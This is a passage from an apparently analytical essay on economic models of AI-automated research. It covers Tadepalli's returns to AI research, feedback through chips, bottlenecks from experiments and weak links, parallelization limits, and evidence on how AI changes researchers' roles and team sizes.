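Now suppose that AI labour is unlimited. Because σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task with unlimited work adds nothing to the average. Only the human tasks still count, and they make up a share 1 − α of the total. The L human researchers can leave everything else to AI and concentrate on these, which gives each of them L/(1−α) units of work. Total research is then

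R = ((1−α) · (L/(1−α))^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)) = L · (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Without AI, total research would be L. The ceiling on research is therefore (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times the human level, however many copies of the AI run. If AI can do 80% of the tasks and σ is 0, the ceiling is 5, because people can put five times as much work into the remaining fifth. If σ is 0.61, the ceiling is about 62, because plentiful work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage on the others. With a duplication parameter of 0.75, 62 times as much research would at first make progress about 22 times as fast.

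Getting close to this ceiling would take an enormous AI workforce. The following figures come from solving Tadepalli's model with σ at 0.61.

| AI workforce, compared with the human one | Research if AI can do 80% of tasks | Research if AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.9 times the human level | 11 times |
| 100 times | 33 times | 68 times |
| 1,000 times | 52 times | 207 times |
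| Unlimited | 62 times | 367 times |

Whether number or ability matters more depends on which is already plentiful. If the AI workforce is ten times the human one, raising AI capability from 80% to 90% would increase research by about a tenth, while having ten times as many AI workers would more than triple it. If the AI workforce is a thousand times the human one, adding unlimited copies would increase research by less than a fifth, while the same rise in capability would quadruple it.

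### Could AI progress keep itself going?

Better AI can do more AI research, which leads to better AI. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains the usual test of whether this loop would accelerate once AI had fully automated the research. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research effort behind it, the returns to research outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the same two forces and finds that acceleration need not begin at any particular level of AI capability. If organisations share their improvements, AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying even when no single organisation's research is.

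Tadepalli replaces the usual test with two, both for a fixed number of computers and human researchers. Each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double the AI workforce (the efficiency test) and more than double the ceiling (the capability test). Passing one test can't make up for failing the other. An AI that passes only the efficiency test eventually has plenty of labour but too few tasks to use it on. One that passes only the capability test can do more and more tasks, but its workforce grows too slowly to cover them.

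He measures the returns on each side as

efficiency returns = g_E / g_R and capability returns = g_H / ((1−σ) · g_R),

where g_R is the growth rate of research effort, g_E is the growth rate of efficiency, and g_H is the rate at which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Progress keeps accelerating if both returns are above 1.

The number of research staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year. The logarithmic growth rates are 0.86 and 0.92, and dividing the second by the first gives efficiency returns of 1.07. This means each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is barely enough to keep the loop going.

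Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimates for each model. This is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Since 2023 the longest time horizon has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and excludes the rest because it came from more computing power. This gives capability returns of 3.45, so each doubling of research effort raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

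All of these inputs are uncertain, so he ran 200,000 simulations that drew each of them from a plausible range.

| | Baseline estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

AI progress sustained its own acceleration in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of that happening, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The capability estimate is also less secure than it appears. Its median in the simulations is only 2.01, because the ranges for two of the inputs extend much further below his baseline values than above them.

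His more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. It had the lower returns in 80% of simulations. Acceleration occurred in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none of those with the slowest fifth. The four estimates of efficiency growth he combines range from about 9% a year to 3.2-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate of about sixfold a year for the efficiency of training AI models. If the efficiency of running them improved as fast, efficiency returns would be about 2.1. However, lowering the baseline returns by just 6% would prevent lasting acceleration in the model.

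A task's length may be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. An experienced researcher might need only ten minutes to choose between two research directions, while an AI that can write a day's worth of good code might still choose badly. Tadepalli assumes AI can do every task up to a certain length and none above it. If many of the remaining tasks are short but depend on judgement, longer time horizons would raise the ceiling more slowly than he estimates.

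Tadepalli's model also keeps part of the assumption he objects to. Within a single task, better work counts as more work, so enough weak attempts can still equal one brilliant attempt. He accepts this and thinks it more reasonable for one task than for research as a whole. But it means that, in the model, an AI with better judgement than any human researcher is only a more efficient researcher. If such judgement could open up directions that no amount of ordinary work would find, the model underestimates the value of ability.

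The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and in the model AI never takes over every task. If it did, the limit set by humans would disappear, but the workforce would still have to grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research.

### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

AI could also speed up research outside software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of sectors in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. Better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. The model also includes an economic loop, much like Karnofsky's, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these loops are together strong enough to overcome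 the diminishing returns to ideas.

A simplified case with only software and chips shows how the loops add up. Suppose AI does all the software research, and that a 1% rise in AI labour raises the effort going into chip research by f%, where f is the automated share. The amount of AI labour is proportional to the efficiency of the software times the performance of the chips. If S is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, and H is the same for chips, growth accelerates when

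S + f · H > 1.

If S is 0.8, software alone cannot sustain the acceleration. But Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips imply an H of about 5, so automating just 5% of chip research adds 0.25 and brings the total to 1.05. A little automation elsewhere could therefore matter a great deal if the returns to software research are close to 1, as Tadepalli's estimate suggests. This simple version assumes that better chips reach data centres as soon as engineers design them, but companies have to manufacture and install them first.

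Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation with values matched to recent trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led within six years to a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite output. No real economy could reach infinite output, so the result suggests that growth would become extremely fast until something outside the model stopped it.

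The simulation assumes that AI can do all of software research, whereas in Tadepalli's model people always keep some of the tasks. Davidson and colleagues report that their result holds despite bottlenecks as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough. This condition is close to Tadepalli's capability test, which his estimates suggest AI would probably pass. The result also assumes that relationships from a period when people did most of the research would still hold when machines did nearly all of it, and nobody has data on that yet.

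Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50% for software improvements, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These are rough judgements based on qualitative arguments. Software has the lowest odds, but it could speed up soonest because it needs no new factories.

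The philosopher Toby Ord argues that growth towards a singularity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that much depends on how long each round of AI self-improvement takes. If each round takes six months, and the first four multiply capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, AI will be 1,024 times as capable after two years. That is faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite after any number of rounds.

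### What is scarce when genius is cheap?

A large supply of machine minds would also change which problems human researchers should work on. Agrawal and colleagues model a manager who sends questions either to routine workers or to geniuses. Each question lies at a distance d from one whose answer everybody knows. A routine worker extrapolates from the known answer, and the result is worth 1 − d/q. It is worth nothing at distance q, and beyond that it is better not to answer. A genius works out the exact answer from scratch, but this takes more effort for more distant questions, so the result is worth 1 − ηd², where η measures how steeply the effort rises with distance.

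For example, let q be 0.25, and let η be 1 for human geniuses and 2 for AI ones, which are less efficient.

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If there are no AI geniuses, the manager should assign the few human ones to questions just beyond the reach of routine workers, where they add most, rather than to the most distant ones. Geniuses add 0.39 to what a routine worker would achieve at a distance of 0.1, 0.94 at 0.25 and 0.75 at 0.5.

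When AI geniuses are unlimited, a human genius is worth only 0.06 more than an AI one at a distance of 0.25, but 0.25 more at a distance of 0.5, so human geniuses should move to the most distant questions. At first, managers leave routine workers where they are and use AI for questions that previously went unanswered. Later they reconsider the routine work too, and because AI does it better at every distance in this example, it replaces all the routine workers.

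Agrawal and colleagues assign the most distant questions to human geniuses only because they assume that AI is never more efficient than a human genius. If AI geniuses were more efficient, human geniuses would not do better at any distance. Recent results make the assumption doubtful, at least in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues cite, among other examples, an AI-constructed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and had stumped mathematicians for decades.

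The model also describes how to share out questions at a given moment, not how fast knowledge grows. In the model, nobody else can build on a genius's answer. In real research, an answer far from existing knowledge can give routine workers a new place to extrapolate from, which would make distant questions a better use of scarce genius than the model implies.

In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a comment on this work, Garicano (2025) asks what would be scarce if AI were abundant. His answer depends partly on whether there are more problems than computers can handle. If there are, computing power is scarce, and people's time stays valuable because it saves computing power. If computers outnumber the available problems and AI can work without people, the income goes to whoever owns the problems, and people who know less than the AI lose their jobs. But if every problem still needs a person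 somewhere, human time is the limit, however cheap AI becomes. Legal liability and the variety of real cases keep people involved in radiology, and Garicano thinks this explains why demand and pay for radiologists are at record levels, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training them.

The supply of problems can also grow, but someone has to define each job, provide the data and check the result. Suppose a solved problem is worth $1 and AI solves 80% of those it attempts. If preparing a problem costs 30 cents, each attempt earns an average of 50 cents after that cost, and firms will keep preparing problems until they have used all the available computing power. If it costs 90 cents, each attempt loses an average of 10 cents, so firms will stop preparing new problems and leave some computers idle. In research, the benefit of more machine minds would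 then be limited by how fast someone could turn vague aims into problems with checkable answers. AI might learn to do much of this preparation too, which would lower its cost.

In *Digital Abundance Meets Scarce Architects*, Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Saint-Jacques (2022) assume, contrary to Karnofsky, that most growth needs a scarce input that digital technology cannot duplicate. They call this input a "bottleneck"; Benzell and Brynjolfsson had called it "genius" in an earlier model. When ordinary labour and capital depend heavily on the scarce input, making them more abundant lowers their price and their share of income.

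Suppose every project needs one architect and ten programmers, so a hundred architects and a thousand programmers can run 100 projects. If software does the work of another thousand programmers, there will still be only 100 projects, and programmers' pay will fall because the supply of programming work is twice what the projects need. This would explain why cheap digital technology has not made growth faster, but the same limit would apply to machine genius only if machines could not do the architects' work. If they could, the number of projects would rise until something else ran short.

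## What would still limit innovation if capable minds were plentiful?

If machines could do most of the thinking in research, progress would depend more on what thinking can't replace. A cancer researcher with a perfect plan still needs cells, instruments, volunteers for a trial and permission to run it. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much these needs would slow progress and how much abundant machine thinking could reduce them.

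### Experiments and materials

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to research. If thinking takes a fraction f of a project's time and becomes S times as fast, the project becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/S)

times as fast. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 60 weeks of thinking and 40 of experiments. If thinking becomes 100 times as fast, it takes 0.6 weeks and the whole project takes 40.6, so the project goes about 2.5 times as fast. Speeding up thinking another hundredfold would save less than a week. Halving the time for experiments would save 20 weeks, and the project would then go nearly five times as fast as it did originally.

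This formula describes how long one project takes, not how many projects can run at once. If drug trials take seven years, cheaper discovery could still lead to many more new drugs, but only after a seven-year wait. The wait slows progress more when each project has to build on the results of the last. Three rounds of trials in a row would take 21 years, however clever the researchers were.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, takes up Dario Amodei's question about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra progress comes from extra intelligence. In Jones's model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines. The answer depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, between tasks.

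Suppose first that machines get better at the tasks they already do. If they account for a share s of research spending, then even infinitely productive machines would multiply the speed of progress only by

(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)).

This has the same form as Tadepalli's ceiling, but uses a share of spending instead of a share of tasks. About a third of American research spending goes on things other than labour, which gives a ceiling of 2.25 when σ is 0.5. Much of that third pays for buildings, materials and instruments such as telescopes and centrifuges, which better AI does not directly improve. If AI does only half of the non-human tasks, the ceiling falls to 1.44.

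The ceiling is much higher if machines also take over tasks that people do now. The figures below use Jones's formula, with σ at 0.5 and machines doing half of all research tasks at the start.

| Share of current human research tasks that machines take over | Speed of progress if machines become 10 times as productive | Speed of progress if their productivity is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 times | 2.25 times |
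| 25% | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 4.1 times | 9 times |
| 80% | 9.6 times | 56 times |
| 90% | 14 times | 225 times |

Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. On these figures, machines would have to take over at least about 53% of current human research tasks to achieve that, no matter how numerous or productive the machines were. The figures describe only the initial speed of progress, which would fall if ideas got harder to find.

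Much smaller gains would still matter. Jones compares productivity growth of 1.8% a year with 2.6%. After 150 years, people would be about 15 times as rich at the lower rate and about 47 times as rich at the higher.

A σ of 0.5 is typical of the estimates that Ahmadpoor and Jones made in 2019 for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They studied how teams' results varied with their members, so their estimates may not apply to machines and experiments. Jones also points to cases where one step in research became vastly faster. For example, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins, greatly sped up one step in drug design but did not by itself speed up the whole process very much. This is good evidence that speeding up a single step is not enough. But as in Charles Jones's example of inverting matrices, some of the remaining slow steps, such as choosing which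 protein to target, also consisted of thinking.

Plentiful capable minds should speed up some fields much more than others. Jones expects very capable AI to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) adds that the benefits also depend on the available data, which is plentiful in biology, whereas physics has few anomalies for AI to work on.

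The main reply is that AI could improve the experiments themselves by choosing the most informative ones, replacing some with simulations and designing equipment that runs many at once. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that limits of this kind would slow a rapid acceleration without preventing it. To fit a century of progress into a decade, the 100-week project would have to take 10 weeks, which leaves about 9.4 weeks for experiments that now take 40. The experiments would have to run a little over four times as fast, or about nine times as fast if they took 90 of the 100 weeks. This seems achievable where simulations are accurate, but much harder where researchers have to wait five years to see whether patients survive.

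### Weak links across the economy

Faster research in a few fields may do little for overall living standards. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck", because slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. In an earlier model he developed with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones (2019), machines take over a growing share of tasks, but the tasks that people still do limit total output. Growth in the model can explode only if machines eventually do every task, in research as well as production.

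Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build on that model. They first ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy. Output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% at their preferred value of 0.3. They estimate that work that someone could do remotely at a computer makes up a third of the economy. If all of that work became infinitely productive, output would rise by 19% at a σ of 0.3 (they give 18%).

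These gains are small partly because the calculation holds everyone else's work fixed. Benjamin Jones's formula gives larger gains because laboratories can move the money they save to the slow tasks. If the people AI replaced doubled the workforce on the remaining human tasks and were equally good at them, the 19% gain would become about 48%. The result also depends heavily on σ. With σ at 0.75, output would more than triple even if nobody changed jobs.

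Jones and Tonetti then use American history to estimate how fast automation might spread. They find that in private business since 1950, machines have improved at the tasks they do at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. On this account, better machines mattered mainly because firms kept automating more tasks.

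The measure of automation is the weak point. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list important tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the years. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

In one of their forecasts, AI continues the historical pattern, and growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. People in 2060 are then 13% richer than they would be at steady growth. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

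Which path the economy follows depends on how strongly ideas and automation reinforce each other. When the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth explodes if

(λ/β) · (h + m · s/(1−s)) > 1,

where λ and β are the duplication and difficulty parameters, h and m are how strongly new ideas raise the productivity of people and of machines, and s is now capital's share of income. Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1, β at 3 and h at 0.5, and s settles at about 0.36. In the historical case m is about 4.1 and the total is about 0.95, just below the threshold. Growth would then eventually reach 19% a year, but extremely slowly. In the computer case m is about 10 and the total is about 2. The weak links in this model therefore mostly delay fast growth.

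Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to the assumption of weak links. Timing is also disputed. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti consider, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) gives a reason to expect the weak links to disappear. He assumes that AI will be able to do any kind of work with some finite amount of computing power, and that computing power will keep growing without limit. Suppose AI did more and more of most kinds of work while people did a fixed amount of something essential, such as producing energy. That work would become increasingly valuable until it was worth using AI for it, even if that took a lot of computing power. People might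 still do work that growth does not depend on, perhaps in arts and crafts or hospitality.

Output in Restrepo's model then grows as fast as computing power. The same applies to research, so technology could keep advancing even with a shrinking population, though without a singularity. But this result is about the distant future and doesn't show how long the weak links would last. Restrepo also counts the energy and machines needed for physical work as part of computing power, so he assumes physical resources will keep growing too.

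### The physical side of production

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people can do remotely, and a physical sector. Surgery takes a great deal of thought, but it belongs to the physical sector because the surgeon has to be there. The two sectors are complements, so each is worth more when there is plenty of the other.

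A simple version gives the sectors equal weight and sets σ at 0.5. If P is physical output and I is the output of the intelligence sector, total output is

Y = 1 / (0.5/P + 0.5/I).

If P and I both start at 1, so does Y. Multiplying I by 10 raises total output to 1.82, and multiplying it by 100 raises it to 1.98. Total output can never exceed 2 unless P grows. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. With I at 100, doubling P would raise total output from 1.98 to 3.92.

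They expect AI to run into this limit because the two sectors improve at such different speeds. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. The price of a given amount of AI work halves about every six months, so it falls by the same proportion in about 14 months. Robot prices are also falling more slowly now than they did before.

The evidence that the two sectors are complements is less direct. Kording and Marinescu take their main value for σ from research on labour and capital in manufacturing. They also note that computers and communications technology added no more than about one percentage point to annual growth, even at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s. In Denmark, workers who used AI chatbots saved about 3% of their time, but this figure is early and doesn't cover AI that can carry out long tasks by itself.

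Their evidence about human intelligence is weaker still. One long study of gifted children rejected two future Nobel prizewinners because their IQ scores were too low. This suggests that childhood IQ tests are a poor way to find great scientists, but it doesn't show that extra intelligence is of little use. François Chollet, an AI researcher quoted in Asia Times, makes the more radical claim that intelligence itself has an upper limit, so improving it is like making a ball rounder. Even if he is right, society could gain from having more minds near the limit.

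Kording's *Intelligence saturation*, a shorter account of the theory, compares AI to a baseball player. However clever the player was, some balls would still be too fast or too far away to reach. A reader replied that the argument depends mainly on robots. If poor control limits robots more than poor hardware does, smarter AI would make the physical sector grow too. In the example above, multiplying I by 10 raises total output to 1.82, but doubling P as well would raise it to 3.33. Someone would still have to build the robots, so the physical sector would probably grow more slowly than AI, but its growth would keep raising the limit on output.

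### How many researchers can work at once

Philip Trammell, now at the research organisation Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that there is a limit to how much progress a team can make in a day, however large the team. The idea production function has no such limit, because it assumes that extra researchers always speed up progress, even if each one adds less than the last.

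His example is a factory that wants to produce robots faster. Engineers have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. With today's tools, extra engineers could not do away with these rounds. An accurate simulation of the production line would let them test many changes at the same time, so the factory could make good use of more engineers. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". In his model, the research effort that counts is the smaller of two quantities:

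useful effort = the smaller of the effort available and the effort that can be useful at once.

Suppose a field has 500 researchers and could use 1,000. Each year, AI increases the number of researchers tenfold, while better tools double the number the field can use. After three years there are 500,000 researchers, but the field can use only 8,000, so useful effort has grown 16-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

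Trammell considers three cases in which AI has fully automated research, assuming that progress would otherwise accelerate without end. If tools for working in parallel improve at least as fast as research effort grows, they don't hold progress back. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate but cannot make it rise indefinitely.

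AI research is also limited by steps that must happen in order. Training an AI model involves long sequences of calculations, each needing the result of the one before. A company with more computers can train more models at once, but needs faster chips or better methods to finish each one sooner. A million AI researchers would also have to combine their findings and avoid repeating one another's work.

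Trammell accepts that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, so replacing people with machines could greatly raise the number who can work together. But that increase might happen only once, while the number of AI researchers could keep growing afterwards. Trammell also accepts that AI could speed up research without adding researchers, by getting better at choosing what to investigate.

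Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of research effort usually limited progress more than the difficulty of working in parallel did. This supports the view that minds have been scarce, though it is his judgement rather than an estimate. Nobody has measured how fast tools for parallel research improve. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, to see when adding agents stops helping.

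### Institutions and adoption

Researchers also spend time waiting for other people's decisions. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists approvals for research on people and animals, safety checks for work with dangerous microbes, and legal agreements between universities to share data, each of which can take many months. Training a scientist takes years, visas can delay the hiring of foreign researchers, and revising a paper for a journal can take years.

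Plentiful machine minds would remove the delays in training and hiring, but researchers would still have to wait for approvals and legal agreements, and reviewers would have more results to check. Blekhman's list shows that the delays are real, but it doesn't show how much faster science would go without them.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than progress in AI's capabilities will. They classify views of AI by whether they take its potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. They say many heads of AI companies take the potential seriously but not the obstacles, because they expect superintelligence to remove them. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. Their essay announces a new research organisation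 to study these obstacles, and the claim about speed is one of the organisation's founding theses rather than a finding.

Slow adoption directly delays the benefits of inventions. It can also delay inventing indirectly by discouraging inventors, who need customers to repay the cost of research. In Kremer's example, an idea that costs $1 million to find and is worth $1 to each user needs a million users to repay its cost. If capable minds were plentiful, finding the idea would cost less, so fewer users would be enough. The number of users needed would fall less for an idea whose main costs are factories, trials or retraining staff.

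People can also change institutions. According to Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They think the useful question is whether people can redesign the trials. AI could help by finding suitable patients, preparing applications and spotting side effects sooner. But if a regulator wants five-year survival data, the trial will take at least five years unless the regulator accepts an earlier sign that the drug works.

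## Does AI make human researchers broader or narrower?

As long as people do part of the research, AI may change how they divide it among themselves. Benjamin Jones's burden of knowledge makes experts narrower because learning takes so long. If AI can supply some of the expertise they lack, they could work on more subjects with fewer colleagues. A biologist who can't program, for example, may no longer need a programmer. But AI could also make people's work narrower. If the biologist can write a whole paper with AI, the programmer no longer has to help with the writing and can spend all day on code.

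### What people can do and what they do

In their work on AI in science, Agrawal and colleagues distinguish tasks that AI opens to more people from tasks that it concentrates among experts. In the social sciences, for example, AI lets people without much technical training analyse data. In theoretical physics, AI can explore possible solutions, but people still need deep expertise to use them, so experts gain most.

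A team may not put more people on a task even if more people can do it. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, argue that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, will lead teams to put fewer people on each task. Suppose one author's write-up of a study would be worth 10 units, a second author would add 4 and a third would add 2. If meetings and conflicting edits take away 1.5 units for each extra author, the team does best with three authors. But if AI already supplies half of what the extra authors would have added, the second adds only 2 units and the third only 1, so the team does best with two.

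AI may also narrow each researcher's role, even if it enables them to do more kinds of work than before. People often take part in several stages of a project only because they know something the others need. For instance, the person who ran the analysis may help with the writing just to explain one odd result. If AI can explain the code and summarise the choices behind it, that person can leave the writing to someone else.

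### Roles within teams after ChatGPT

Bianchini and Coroama tested these predictions on 117,211 papers that the journal PLOS ONE published between 2018 and 2025. The journal makes authors state who did what, using 14 standard roles such as software and supervision. Bianchini and Coroama grouped these roles into six activities and calculated the share of each paper's authors who took part in each. The last column of the table adjusts for differences in team size, field, experience and international collaboration.

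| Activity | Share of authors taking part, 2018–19 | Share of authors taking part, 2024–25 | Adjusted change from 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 77.8% | 79.2% | −2.7 points |
| Ideas and methods | 66.5% | 65.1% | −2.6 points |
| Experiments and analysis | 67.7% | 65.7% | −0.9 points |
| Coordination | 39.4% | 39.2% | −1.4 points |
| Data and coding | 39.9% | 42.6% | About 0 |
| Funding and resources | 30.9% | 29.3% | No clear change |

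These changes are small. In teams of ten, a fall of 2.6 percentage points means that one fewer person contributes ideas on about one paper in four. By 2025 the average author took part in 0.08 fewer of the six activities than in 2022, a fall of about 2.5% from a typical 3.2. The overlap between two authors' activities fell by 0.018 from a typical value of about 0.52, on a scale where 1 means they did exactly the same things.

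The choice of 2022 as the starting point matters a great deal, because authors had been taking on more activities before then, and a growing share had been helping with the writing. The later fall mostly undid this rise. Roles were about as broad in 2024–25, when the average author took part in 3.21 activities, as in 2018–19, when the average was 3.22.

Nearly all of the change came from new teams, whose exact set of authors had never published together before. By 2025 their members took part in 0.087 fewer activities than in 2022. Teams that had already published together showed no clear departure from their earlier trend. Bianchini and Coroama attribute this difference to established teams' settled habits, which are hard to renegotiate.

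This event study compares authors' roles before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Nearly everyone got access to ChatGPT at once, so there is no control group of similar teams without it. The study can show that the trend in authors' roles changed at about that time, but not that AI caused the change. Even the change in trend is a little uncertain, because the earlier trend is based on only four years, two of them during the pandemic.

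Comparing new teams with established ones rules out causes that affected both equally, since only the new teams changed. Bianchini and Coroama know of no other development that fits the size, timing and pattern of the changes. But something else might have affected new teams in particular. For example, people who first met on video calls during the pandemic may have divided their work differently from people who met in person afterwards.

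The pattern across activities also fits the theory only partly. Bianchini and Coroama expected AI to affect analysis, coding and writing more than ideas. But participation in ideas and methods fell almost as much as participation in writing, and nearly three times as much as participation in experiments and analysis. Yet they cite OpenAI figures showing that only 7% of scientific requests to ChatGPT concerned ideas and hypotheses, against more than 30% for writing. The contribution statements may also miss changes in coding, because they record only whether someone took part and would look the same if AI cut a week of programming to an hour.

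### Narrower roles, similar subjects

A person's role in a paper can narrow while the range of subjects they study stays the same. Nee and colleagues measured the range of subjects in 47,959 articles from six fields, published between 2010 and 2025. They scored the distance between two topics as 0 if the topics were the same, 1/3 if they shared a subfield, 2/3 if they shared only a field, and 1 if they came from different fields. Between 2010 and 2022, as teams grew, papers narrowed by only 0.014 on this scale. The range of works they cited stayed about the same or widened slightly.

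Individual researchers seem, if anything, to have become slightly broader. Each author's breadth was measured from what they had published in the five years before a given paper. Average breadth was 0.019 higher in 2019–22 than in 2010–14, a difference that could easily be chance. In 2023–25 it was 0.033 higher than in 2010–14, but this rise was only about half as large when breadth was measured from each author's last ten works instead.

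Nee and colleagues found no systematic break in the breadth of papers after 2022. They forecast each field's breadth from earlier trends, and in 2023–25 four fields were narrower than forecast and two were broader. They also compared 83 subfields and found that papers had not changed more in those where AI was already common before 2019 than in the rest. This comparison comes closer to having a control group than Bianchini and Coroama's study did. But it may be a poor control for the effect of chatbots, since a historian who had never used machine learning could start using ChatGPT as easily as a computer scientist could.

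Both studies can be right, because a researcher's role can narrow while the topics of their papers stay the same. An epidemiologist who used to design studies, analyse the data and write the papers may now leave the analysis to a colleague but still publish on the same diseases. A small change in roles at one journal also might not affect the topics of papers across six fields. The five-year histories would also be slow to show any effect of AI on individuals. For a paper published in 2023, they cover 2018 to 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT.

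### Teams may grow before they shrink

If AI replaces colleagues, teams should get smaller, but cheaper research also lets a laboratory take on more work. In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie (2026) models both effects in a laboratory whose leader directs people and AI. The leader's judgement is fixed, and AI takes over a growing share of the other tasks at a lower cost.

In Fourie's benchmark case, AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs. When the model is solved with his values, automating half of the tasks makes the rest of the team about 2.2 times as large, because the laboratory takes on more work. The team keeps growing, reaching 6.5 times its original size when AI does about 93% of the tasks. It then shrinks quickly, and if AI can do everything else, only the leader is left. These figures assume wages stay the same and there is always more worthwhile work to do. A larger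 laboratory might also write more papers instead of putting more authors on each.

Evidence up to the end of 2025 showed no clear effect of this kind. Fourie followed 2,279 heads of research groups and found no detectable difference between computational and physical work in how the number of authors changed as AI improved. He thinks it was too early to see one. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026, 20% regularly used AI agents to write code, and most of the surge in use had begun only in late December 2025. The PLOS ONE papers also end in 2025, so that study and Fourie's mostly cover the period when researchers used chatbots, before such agents were common.

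Fourie expects the number of authors per paper to peak first in algebra, number theory and theoretical computer science, which need no physical work. His central forecast for the peak is 2028, assuming that researchers in these fields eventually use AI for everything it can do. If adoption instead levels off somewhere between 80% and 100%, the chance of any peak is only about even. Some mathematicians already need fewer colleagues. By June 2026, a public list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős included dozens that AI had fully solved.

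Smaller roles and smaller teams could also affect the supply of skilled people. Junior researchers learn which questions are worth asking partly by helping more experienced researchers with their work. Bianchini and Coroama worry that AI will take over the activities that develop this judgement, and Fourie raises a similar concern. If so, AI would reduce the burden of knowledge for today's researchers but make it harder to train their successors. Neither study measures this effect.

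### More papers on fewer topics

Science as a whole can become narrower even if no individual scientist does. Suppose ten scientists each study two topics, with no overlap, so that together they cover 20. If AI works best on problems with plenty of data and they all move towards those problems, they might cover only ten topics, although each still studies two.

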